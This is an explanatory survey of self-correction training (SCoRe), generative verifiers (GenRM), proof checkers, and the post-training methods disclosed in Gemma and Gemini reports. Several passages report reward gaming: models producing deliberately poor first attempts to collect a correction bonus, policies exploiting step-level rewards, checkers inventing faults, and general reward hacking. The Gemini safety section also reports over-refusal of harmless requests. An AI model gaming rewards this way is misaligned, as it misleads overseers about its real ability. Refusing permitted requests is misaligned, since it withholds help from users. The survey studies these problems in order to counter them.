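Online reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, since the model always trains on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When the team rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved and the gap between them stayed the same. On the training problems, writing the best possible first answer and then copying it earns as much reward as learning to correct.

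SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, uses REINFORCE in two stages to make copying less attractive:

1. Stage I rewards only the second answer. It also puts a KL penalty on the first answer that is 10 times the usual strength for mathematics and 25 times for code. This keeps the first answers close to the original model's, mistakes included, so the model can earn more only by writing better second answers.
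2. Stage II rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress between them.

Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In Stage II the second answer earns r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10. Leaving out the KL penalty, the four cases are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second, no bonus | Reward for the second, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
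| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second answer's reward can also be written as 11r₂ − 10r₁. Once the first answer exists, r₁ is fixed, so the bonus never changes which second answer is best. The bonus makes a correct second answer count eleven times as much relative to the KL penalty. It also raises the reward for a successful correction to 11, compared with 1 for repeating a right answer.

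A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total, while two right answers earn 2, so a model trained on the total would do best to get the first answer wrong and then correct it. SCoRe removes this direct incentive by crediting each answer only with its own reward. A similar problem arose in *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a project on writing code that reproduces charts. When the researchers optimized the whole exchange with a bonus of only 0.1, the model began to produce extremely poor first attempts. They got their best results by first rewarding only the second attempt and later the whole exchange, the same order as in SCoRe.

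### How much SCoRe corrected

For code, the team trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and tested it on HumanEval. The baselines included Self-Refine, which only prompts a model to criticize and revise its own work.

| Test and model | Method | First answer right | Second answer right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
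| | Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro | Untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| | Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| | Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Before training, accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts, and after training it rose by 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers. The share of problems where the model did this fell by 14.4 points, while the share where it fixed a wrong answer rose by only 1.2. Out of 500 problems, the trained model fixed 29 answers and spoiled 7.

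The code result is better evidence of real correction, although HumanEval has only 164 problems. SCoRe fixed its solutions to 25 of them and broke 5. Pair-SFT was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2 (59.8% against 60.6%), but it made its own programs worse when revising them.

Kumar and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested each version on MATH:

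| Version | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| STaR instead of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% |

Stage I and the bonus add 15 and 9 correct answers, respectively, on 500 problems. The study gives no error ranges, so these gains are plausible but not established. The last row is a stronger challenge to the method, because ordinary reinforcement learning got 61.8% right with one answer, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's score with two.

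An alternative to self-correction is self-consistency, in which the model writes many independent solutions and the most common answer is chosen. With 32 solutions per problem, this voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 solutions and correcting each once raised it by 10.5 points with the same number of generations. Asking the model for up to ten successive attempts added little beyond the second, perhaps because training used only two.

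Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, independently reimplemented SCoRe and used it to train Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. Across nine benchmarks, Qwen's first answers averaged 55.3% accuracy with SCoRe, close to the 54.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness. Gemma's averaged 32.9% with SCoRe and 37.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper also tested the models by showing them arguments against their answers. Gemma kept a right answer when shown a wrong argument 32% of the time after SCoRe training, up from 25% before, while Qwen did so 50% of the time, down from 53%.

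The test is hard for SCoRe because the method never trains on counterarguments and these runs lasted 100 to 250 steps, compared with 1,500 to 3,000 in the original. Still, the results suggest that learning to reread an answer doesn't teach a model when to defend it. Rewarding the models directly for judging objections raised both figures to 89%, but the models then accepted fewer valid objections.

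### GenRM: a checker that writes its verdict

GenRM separates checking from answering, and its checker supplies the scores for best-of-N sampling. The usual checker for this job is a classifier. Like a reward model, it has an extra output layer, which here gives r, the estimated chance that a solution is right. For a problem x with a right solution y₊ and a wrong solution y₋, its loss is

−log r(x, y₊) − log(1 − r(x, y₋)).

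Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, dropped the extra layer. They appended a question asking whether the answer is correct and trained the model to write the next word:

−log P("Yes" | x, y₊) − log P("No" | x, y₋).

The score is the probability of "Yes". The two losses are nearly identical, and the plain version of GenRM matched the classifier or slightly beat it. GenRM's advantage is that it can still generate text, so it can reason through a solution before judging it. In one example, a solution to a word problem about streaming services overlooked the word "each" and counted the cost of one service instead of two. The classifier scored this solution at 0.999, while GenRM with reasoning scored it at 0.0015.

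A written check can contain mistakes, so GenRM samples 32 checks of each solution and averages the probability of "Yes". If three checks gave 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score would be 0.4, so the mistaken 0.9 would not decide the outcome.

The training examples came from about 7,200 school problems in GSM8K. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and the team used up to 16 right and 16 wrong ones. The same model wrote the checks. Keeping only the checks with a correct verdict still left many worthless ones, because a guess is right half the time. The team therefore gave Gemini a correct solution while it wrote each check, then left that solution out of the training data so that the finished checker would work without one.

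Zhang and colleagues also added the ordinary imitation loss on correct solutions, usually with a weight of one quarter on GSM8K. Training the model to solve problems made it better at checking answers, up to a point, and training it to check answers also improved its solutions.

Mahan and colleagues introduced a different method, also called GenRM, at about the same time. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) notes that they used it to predict human judgements more generally.

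### Results with Gemma checkers

The main experiments used a Gemma 2 9B checker to choose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 73% for a single solution to 93.4% with 16 to choose from. The same checker, with no training on harder mathematics, raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6% with 32 solutions. Most of such gains would come from any trained checker, as the mathematics tests in MMLU show:

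| MMLU test | One solution | Classifier picks | GenRM with reasoning picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Reasoning added 0.5 to 3.5 points to the classifier's result, with larger gains on the harder tests. The two hardest have only about 100 questions each, so this trend is only suggestive. GenRM's lead was much larger on artificial tasks such as sorting words, where a program could write flawless checks for training. There a Gemma 2B checker raised accuracy from 5% to 45.3%, nearly as high as a perfect checker would have. The quality of the training checks may therefore limit GenRM more than its design does.

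Sampling more checks per solution improved results at every size of Gemma tested, and two sampled checks worked better than the single most probable one. The trained Gemma checkers also outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model, when the team prompted Gemini to check solutions and sampled the same number of checks from it.

### What the checks cost

On MATH, GenRM with about five solutions matched the classifier with 32, which Zhang and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency. But those five solutions need 160 written checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, a group that included two of GenRM's main contributors, counted this cost. With S solutions, V checks of each, and checks that are λ times as long as solutions, the cost in units of one solution is

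S · (1 + λV).

Each check by their fine-tuned checkers took twice as much compute as a solution (λ = 2), so generating five solutions and checking each 32 times would take as much compute as generating 325 solutions, compared with 32 for voting among 32 solutions. The table compares GenRM with voting, which stops improving after a certain number of solutions.

| Solver and test | Compute GenRM needs to match voting | GenRM's eventual lead | Compute needed for that lead |
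|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8 points | 128 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4 points | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7 points | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model), AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5 points | 16 times |

The MATH test used a sample of 128 problems, so 3.8 points is about five problems. The evidence for GenRM is stronger on difficult questions, where the right answer may not be the most common one. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, a Llama checker trained only on MATH nearly doubled the score from voting, using 256 times the compute. This also suggests that checkers can work on unfamiliar problems, at least within competition mathematics.

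A small classifier may be a better choice than a generative checker at ordinary compute budgets. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters. Checking 32 solutions with it took 2% as much compute as writing them. One round of written checks from Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative checker, took about 76 times as much compute as the classifier, partly because Heimdall is much larger.

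On AIME 2025, a single solution was right 51.9% of the time, and letting the classifier choose among 32 raised this to 60.8%. Voting reached 66.6%, and combining voting with the classifier reached 69.1%. The combined method picks the answer whose solutions have the highest average score, after a deduction for answers that few solutions share. With a large enough compute budget, written checks did better than the combined method.

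### Checking each step

A checker trained on final answers learns to score a solution highly even if it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Process-level checkers instead score every step. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes their standard loss as the classifier's loss summed over the steps of a solution.

People can provide the labels, which is expensive, or a model can generate them by sampling. The model completes a partial solution many times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the label for the latest step. If six of eight completions succeed after step three but only one of eight after step four, step four probably contains the mistake.

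The survey cites evidence that checkers trained on these labels are worse at finding wrong steps than a language model acting as a judge, and notes that policies often exploit flaws in step-level rewards. DeepSeek's researchers found that, in large-scale reinforcement learning, such checkers did not help enough to justify the compute they used. As a compromise, GenRM examines a solution step by step but needs a label only for the final verdict.

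### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI announced o1 in the same month that SCoRe appeared, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Both models write long chains of reasoning in which they can test a result, abandon it and start again. A model that does this within one response doesn't need a separate request to look for errors, so SCoRe's two-turn set-up now has little practical use.

It is less clear how much these models correct themselves. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first complete answer, using 3,427 responses from each model on five mathematics benchmarks. Over 90% of the later passages only confirmed the earlier answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. Together, the later passages made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

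This is close to the behavior Kumar and colleagues set out to prevent, in which a model gives a strong first answer and then barely changes it, and it works well. But the study counts only what comes after a complete answer, so it misses corrections made during the derivation, which may provide much of the benefit.

Fine-tuning on long responses had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues trained one model on responses cut off after the first candidate answer and another on responses cut off after the sixth, using the same total amount of text. The model trained on longer responses was about 4 points more accurate, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

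SCoRe's negative result about fine-tuning has held up better than its training method. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) groups SCoRe with later work showing that self-correction becomes usable through reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning.

### Checkers for proofs

Rewarding final answers does not work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way often accept invalid proofs, including ones with obvious gaps. The paper's remedy develops the ideas behind both GenRM and SCoRe.

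Like GenRM, the checker writes an analysis of a proof and then a score, but it is trained with reinforcement learning on scores from mathematicians (0, 0.5 or 1). A checker could earn full reward for the right score even if it invented the faults, so the team trained another model to judge whether the reported faults exist. Adding this model's judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the same model.

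The checker then becomes the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. The policy must also grade its own proof, and it earns

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is the checker's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score, and m rates the policy's analysis. With a sound analysis (m = 1), the main cases are:

| Proof | Policy's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Complete | 0 |
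| Flawed | Flawed | 0.24 |
| Complete | Flawed | 0.76 |
| Complete | Complete | 1 |

A model gets some reward for admitting a flaw in its proof, but less than for writing a proof without one. SCoRe's bonus rewards improvement, so a model can benefit from a bad first attempt, whereas under this reward it has no advantage in writing a bad proof.

At test time the system wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, compared with a best human score of 90. Training still needed human labels at the start, but in the last two rounds the checkers labeled new proofs themselves.

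*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar loop of a generator, a verifier and a reviser in Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent built on Gemini Deep Think. This similarity does not show that Google trained Aletheia with SCoRe or GenRM. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help. It also attempted ten unpublished lemmas from mathematicians' current research, and most assessors accepted six of its solutions.

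Those solutions are written in ordinary mathematical prose, so they needed assessors. A proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, needs no learned checker. In August 2026, OpenAI released its model Astra's results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates.

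## Which methods were used to train Gemma

Google publishes a technical report with each generation of Gemma, but the post-training account rarely fills a page, and the papers on individual methods sometimes add what it leaves out. Evidence that links a method to Gemma comes in four kinds:

- The Gemma report itself names the method.
- The method's own paper states that Google trained a released Gemma model with it.
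- Researchers tested the method on a Gemma model, with no sign that the result became a release.
- Nothing connects the method to Gemma.

A test on Gemma is not evidence that Google used a method to train the released models. The WARP team, for example, trained a Gemma 7B policy that outscored the released Gemma 1.1, but only as a research result. Shared authors are not evidence either. Daniele Calandriello, first author of the paper on online IPO, is among the many contributors to Gemma 4, but the Gemma 4 report does not mention IPO.

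Even when Google is known to have used a method, it is hard to say how much the method helped, because most releases also changed the training data, the reward model or the larger "teacher" model that the new model learned to imitate.

### Gemma 1: a conventional recipe

According to *Gemma* (2024), the developers of the first release, in February 2024, fine-tuned the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on English prompts with human-written and synthetic responses. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to human preference pairs and trained the policy with "a variant of REINFORCE" and a KL penalty toward the supervised fine-tuned model. They used none of the methods that Google's researchers had published the year before.

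A more capable language model compared the policy's answers with a baseline's, which helped the developers choose settings and limit reward hacking. The developers used this AI feedback to evaluate policies, not to label training pairs, so it is not RLAIF.

Human raters compared the finished models with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct. Gemma 7B won 51.7% of comparisons on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts and 58% on about 400 safety prompts, with ties split evenly. Gemma 2B won 41.6% and 56.5%, respectively.

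### J-BOND in Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma

By May 2024 Google had replaced these chat models with version 1.1, built on the same pre-trained models. According to the release notes on Google's model card, *gemma 1.1 2b it*, the new version was trained with "a novel RLHF method" that led to substantial gains in quality, coding, factuality, instruction following and multi-turn conversation. The notes do not name the method.

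The papers on two related models are equally vague about the training algorithm. *RecurrentGemma* (2024) mentions "a novel RLHF algorithm" for its model, which replaces Gemma's usual attention mechanism with a design that needs less memory on long texts. *CodeGemma* (2024) describes the reinforcement learning algorithm for CodeGemma 1.1, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, as "based on Gemma 1.1".

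In July 2024, Sessa and colleagues wrote in the BOND paper that J-BOND, their method for distilling best-of-N sampling into a model, "was also the algorithm used to fine-tune" Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Their claim is credible because the CodeGemma developers thank Sessa and several of his coauthors for help with reinforcement learning.

How much J-BOND improved Gemma 1.1 is less clear. Google also fixed a bug in multi-turn conversations and stopped the model from always opening with "Sure,", and either change could have improved ratings. Sessa and colleagues cite Gemma 1.1 7B's wins over Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and instruction following as an example of J-BOND's success. But Gemma 1.0 had already clearly beaten that model on safety and roughly matched it on instruction following.

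The research comparisons suggest that the change in algorithm explains only a small part of the gain. In the BOND experiments, the best REINFORCE policy did almost as well against Mistral 7B v2 as the best J-BOND policy, and it matched the score that the released Gemma 1.1 got in the WARP team's tests. If the two sets of tests are comparable, REINFORCE could have produced nearly all of the improvement with the prompts, reward model and settings of the later experiments.

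Results on safety benchmarks were mixed. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Gemma 7B's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 85.1% on questions that the text answers, but fell from 92.5% to 86.1% on questions that it doesn't answer, where the right response is to say so. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the 2B model improved from 31.8 to 44.2 and the 7B model barely changed. These figures come from the technical report. Google's model card lists the two models' version 1.0 TruthfulQA scores the other way round, which would mean that the 7B model improved instead.

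RecurrentGemma also allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Its 9-billion-parameter model is about the same size as Gemma 7B and was pre-trained on the same data. Before instruction tuning, it scored slightly lower, averaging 56.1 across 18 benchmarks against 56.9 for Gemma 7B. After tuning, it beat the same Mistral model on 59.3% of instruction-following prompts, compared with 51.7% for Gemma 1.0. The confidence intervals are about two points either way, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. J-BOND is a plausible explanation, but the two models also differ in architecture, and the supervised data may have changed between releases. The 2-billion-parameter models differed by only two points.

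CodeGemma is the closest to a controlled comparison of training methods. Google updated the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model without releasing a new pre-trained one. It reports that the two chat versions differ only in the reinforcement learning algorithm and in details of how it generated synthetic training data.

| Test | Pre-trained | Chat 1.0 | Chat 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 44.5% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
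| MBPP (Python) | 56.2% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.2% | 41.2% | 47.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.9% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| HumanEval translated to C# | 22.4% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| HumanEval translated to Kotlin | 39.8% | 51.6% | 47.8% |

The gain on HumanEval is about seven problems out of 164. On GSM8K, version 1.0 did worse than its pre-trained model, and version 1.1 did better. Across eight programming languages and two benchmarks, version 1.1 scored higher than version 1.0 in 12 of 16 cases and lower in three.

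The C# jump probably wasn't caused by J-BOND. Google's 2-billion-parameter CodeGemma, a pre-trained model with no preference training, also jumped from 10.6% to 26.1% on the C# version of HumanEval between its two releases. Changes in the data could explain both jumps. The smaller gains could come from J-BOND, the new synthetic data or both.

### Gemma 2: a larger reward model and merged policies

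Google released Gemma 2 in mid-2024 in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and again did not name the algorithm. *Gemma 2* (2024) refers to "a similar RLHF algorithm as Gemma 1.1". Together with the statement in the BOND paper, this suggests that Google used a version of J-BOND, but Sessa and colleagues do not list Gemma 2 among the models that J-BOND trained.

The rest of the recipe changed considerably:

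- A larger teacher model wrote most of the responses for supervised fine-tuning. Google also used distillation on the student's own responses, in which the student writes an answer and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token.
- The new reward model was about ten times the size of the policy and focused more on multi-turn conversation. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models withstand optimization better.
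- Google averaged the weights of models from runs with different settings, citing work by Ramé and colleagues. This corresponds to the merging step in WARP, although WARP's own runs differed only in the order of their prompts. The Gemma 2 developers do not mention WARP's other steps, such as moving the merged policy back toward its starting point.

Human raters compared the new models with Gemma 1.1. The instruction-following score is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction, and the safety score is the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the last column, raters held 500 conversations averaging 8.4 user turns and scored their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

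| Model | Instruction following | Safety | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.3% | 42.8% | 3.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.5% | 57.5% | 3.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.1% | 57.8% | 4.04 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.7% | 55% | 4.20 |

The reinforcement learning algorithm stayed much the same, so these gains must come mainly from the other changes, including better pre-training, and are weak evidence about J-BOND. Google separately tested only distillation during pre-training, which raised a small model's average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. It did not publish a comparison with and without merging, or with the old and new reward models.

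The use of a strong teacher also makes Sharma and colleagues' objection relevant here, that preference training adds little once a strong model has written the supervised examples. Post-training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 52.4 to 59.2 on MBPP and from 71.3 to 72.3 on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Google's figures cover post-training only as a whole, so the preference stage's contribution is unknown.

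### Gemma 3: BOND, WARM and WARP by name

The evidence is strongest for Gemma 3, released in March 2025. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning phase "based on improved versions of" BOND (distilled best-of-N sampling), WARM (averaged reward models) and WARP (averaged policies). It doesn't specify the improvements, so the published algorithms are only an approximate guide to the ones Google used.

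Reinforcement learning followed distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher and used several sources of reward. Averaged reward models, trained on human feedback, scored general quality. Rewards for programming came from running the code, and rewards for mathematics came from comparing the answer with a known solution.

J-BOND as published would not suit right-or-wrong rewards well. It penalizes a response only if the response scores lower than both samples from the anchor, so a wrong answer is penalized only when both anchor answers are right. On a problem that the anchor solves 10% of the time, that happens 1% of the time. In 81% of cases both anchor answers are wrong, and the imitation step then trains the policy on a wrong answer. Any of several changes would fix this, and "improved" may refer partly to such a change.

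Google compared the largest Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models on the same tests:

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| HiddenMath (held-out mathematics problems) | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 29.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.3 | 42.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 56.9 | 67.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 |
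| Chatbot Arena rating | 1220 | 1338 |

The largest gains by far were in mathematics, where Google had added a reward for correct answers. WARM probably contributed little to them, because checking an answer against a known solution requires no reward model. The teacher may have contributed a lot, since a student can learn mathematics by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

The Chatbot Arena rating is closer to what BOND, WARM and WARP optimize, because it comes from people choosing between two anonymous answers. A gap of 118 points means voters should prefer Gemma 3 about 66% of the time. But Google also changed the pre-training data, the teacher and the supervised examples, and began distilling the 27-billion-parameter model during pre-training, unlike with Gemma 2. The ablation experiments, which change one component at a time, focus on the architecture and vision features. The developers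 give no result for a Gemma 3 trained without any of the three methods, so its scores don't show what each one added.

### Gemma 4: a similar approach with a thinking mode

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) is less informative. Google used "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3", and the only significant difference the report describes is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The rest of the account covers data filtering and conversation format. The report does not mention BOND, WARM or WARP, and it does not describe the reward models, the reinforcement learning algorithm or any teacher model.

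Google probably kept some form of the Gemma 3 recipe for Gemma 4, because the developers announce no replacement for it. But "similar" could also describe a recipe that dropped one of the three methods. Long reasoning is one reason to expect changes, since Zhang and Ba found that WARP's KL penalty, which applies to a whole response at once, works badly when responses are long. Sessa and Ramé are both core contributors to Gemma 4, but that doesn't show which methods it used.

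Gemma 4 scored much higher than Gemma 3 on benchmarks, though it used thinking mode, which Gemma 3 does not have. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 89.2%, compared with 20.8% for Gemma 3 27B. On GPQA Diamond the scores were 84.3% and 42.4%, and on a newer edition of LiveCodeBench, 80.0% and 29.1%.

The results of the smallest Gemma 4 model, which has 2.3 billion effective parameters, suggest how much the thinking mode matters. It scored 37.5% on AIME, beating Gemma 3 27B, but only 60.0% on MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 27B scored 67.6%. On Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 in June 2026 and Gemma 3 27B had 1366, so voters should prefer the newer model about 62% of the time. As with Gemma 3, Google published no comparison that isolates the effect of preference training.

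### Methods that no Gemma report names

Most of the methods in this line of research are missing from all of these reports, including SLiC-HF and its successors RSO and LiPO, RLAIF, ReST and ReST-EM, IPO and the wider GPO family, Nash-MD, DRO, online AI feedback, West-of-N, SCoRe and GenRM. GenRM has the closest connection to Gemma, because its main experiments used Gemma models as verifiers. Abbasloo and Cheng later applied SCoRe to Gemma 2 9B. Neither case is evidence of how Google trained a released model.

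Some parts of Gemma's training resemble these methods but did not come from them. For CodeGemma, a language model rated synthetic question-and-answer pairs for helpfulness and correctness, and the developers discarded the poor ones. ReST filters its data similarly, but CodeGemma's pairs came from a separate generation process rather than repeated sampling from the policy itself. Gemma 3's rewards for correct mathematics use the same signal as ReST-EM, but the developers cite DeepSeek and the team behind Tülu 3, not ReST-EM.

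A method's absence from a model's documentation is only weak evidence that Google did not use it. The documents for Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 did not name J-BOND, and nobody outside Google could have identified their "novel" algorithm without one paragraph in the BOND paper.

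## What Gemini's reports disclose about preference training

Google named BOND, WARM and WARP in its Gemma 3 report. It describes the stages of preference training for Gemini, its main commercial model family, but not the algorithms. The post-training and safety sections of the Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 reports name none of the methods covered so far, and neither does the Gemini 3 Pro model card.

### Gemini 1.0: a reward model and RLHF

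The first Gemini models, from December 2023, went through much the same training stages as InstructGPT. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google began with supervised fine-tuning on responses written by experts or a model, some of them revised by humans. Raters then compared candidate responses or rated single ones, and Google trained a reward model on this feedback before using it for reinforcement learning. DRO also uses single ratings, but Google does not explain how its reward model learned from them.

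Google ran the last two stages as a loop. Reinforcement learning kept pushing the reward model to its limits, and the developers kept improving the reward model with new evaluations and data. This addresses the problem of stale reward models that the online-training studies later found, and Gulcehre and colleagues had suggested something similar for ReST a few months earlier. Google also found that the value of human feedback depended greatly on which prompts it chose and how it sampled candidate responses, which fits SLiC-HF's trouble with pairs from other models.

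Google measured what preference training added on questions about images by having raters compare a Gemini Pro model trained with SFT and RLHF with one trained only with SFT. The RLHF version scored +0.22, with an error of 0.06, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. If the steps on the scale match those in the WARP tests, that is equivalent to a rating of "slightly better" on about 45 of every 100 prompts and a tie on the rest. The gain is clear, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of individual parts of the RLHF stage.

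Google used AI feedback in Gemini's safety data. It listed about 20 types of harm and collected prompts likely to provoke them. A language model then revised responses and chose between candidates, guided by "constitutions" adapted from Google's content policies. This method, which Google describes as loosely inspired by Anthropic's Constitutional AI, produced examples for supervised fine-tuning. For the reinforcement learning stage, Google added safety-specific preference data to the reward model's training mixture but did not state whether people or models had labeled it.

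### Gemini 2.5: human and critic feedback

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers the 2.0 and 2.5 models and also discusses Gemini 1.5. Google describes the post-training data for both 1.5 and 2.5 as vetted instruction examples, human preferences and tool-use data. In both generations, it trained the smaller models by distillation from a larger one. Google keeps only a limited number of the larger model's token probabilities at each position, because storing them for the whole vocabulary would take too much space. If the larger model had already gone through preference training, distillation could pass some of the effects of that training to a smaller model.

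The Gemini 2.5 report describes post-training only briefly. Google spent more compute on reinforcement learning, changed the algorithm so that long runs stayed stable, and added "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". Gemini 2.5 Pro's Arena rating was 122 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro's, which implies that voters would prefer it about 67% of the time. Google credits post-training as a whole with contributing to this gain, but the architecture and pre-training data had also changed.

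The safety section is more specific. It describes a procedure called RL\*F, for reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback:

1. Google gathers prompts from conversations between people and models, or between two models, to cover its safety policies and common uses.
2. For each prompt, Google collects a representative sample of model responses, and people judge them, often by comparing several at once.
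3. A Data Reward Model trains on these judgements.
4. A Critic, which is a prompted language model, grades responses against a written rubric.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on a combination of the two scores.

Google gives no formula for combining the reward model and the Critic, and the formula can change which answer wins. Suppose a lively answer that breaks a content policy gets 0.9 from the reward model and 0.2 from the Critic, while a careful answer gets 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, the careful answer wins by 0.70 to 0.55. With 80% of the weight on the reward model, the answer that breaks the policy wins by 0.76 to 0.64. If every answer with a Critic score below 0.5 were rejected, the careful answer would win at any weight.

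The Critic is also easier to change, as the prompted annotator was in Google's online experiments. Developers can rewrite the rubric and test it without running reinforcement learning or collecting data. The Critic is therefore better suited to rules that someone can write down, and the reward model to qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define.

Google's safety results show why it needs both kinds of signal. On its automated tests of English text, Gemini 2.0 Flash broke content policies 12.7% less often than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but its score for helpfulness and instruction following fell by 13.2% because it refused too many harmless requests. The RLAIF tests of harmless dialogue would have missed a problem like this. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 8.2% fewer violations than 1.5 Flash, and its helpfulness score was 13.6% higher. Google trained for fewer refusals in several ways,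 and its results do not isolate the effect of RL\*F.

### RL\*F and RLAIF

RL\*F resembles the RLAIF work by Lee and colleagues, particularly direct RLAIF, in which a prompted model scores each new response during training.

| | Standard RLAIF | Direct RLAIF | RL\*F in Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference labels | None | None | Train the Data Reward Model |
| What the AI judge does | Compares two responses | Scores one response from 1 to 10 | Grades responses against a rubric |
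| Reward for the policy | Reward model trained on AI labels | The judge's score | Combination of reward model and Critic |
| To change the criteria | Relabel the pairs and retrain | Rewrite the prompt | Rewrite the rubric, or collect new human data |

RL\*F differs most from Lee and colleagues' work in its use of human labels. They tested whether AI labels could replace human ones, while Google kept human labels for Gemini and added an AI judge. Lee and colleagues also tried training one reward model on both kinds of label, but found no improvement. RL\*F combines the two signals only at the end, so developers can adjust the weight on each. Google has not published a comparison with either signal alone, so the benefit of combining them is unknown.

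Even a close match would not show that RL\*F came from RLAIF. Both could be based on Constitutional AI, which came before them. Google credits Constitutional AI for its safety data in both Gemini reports, but cites nothing in its description of RL\*F. By 2025, prompting a language model to grade answers was also common well beyond Google. The RLAIF paper might have persuaded the Gemini team that the approach was sound, but nothing in the report shows that it did.

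### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google has disclosed less about the later models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures without explaining it. The phrase matches the full name of RL\*F, so Google probably kept some form of it. According to the card, the post-training data includes instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and human preference data, and the reinforcement learning can use data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for details of the training data.

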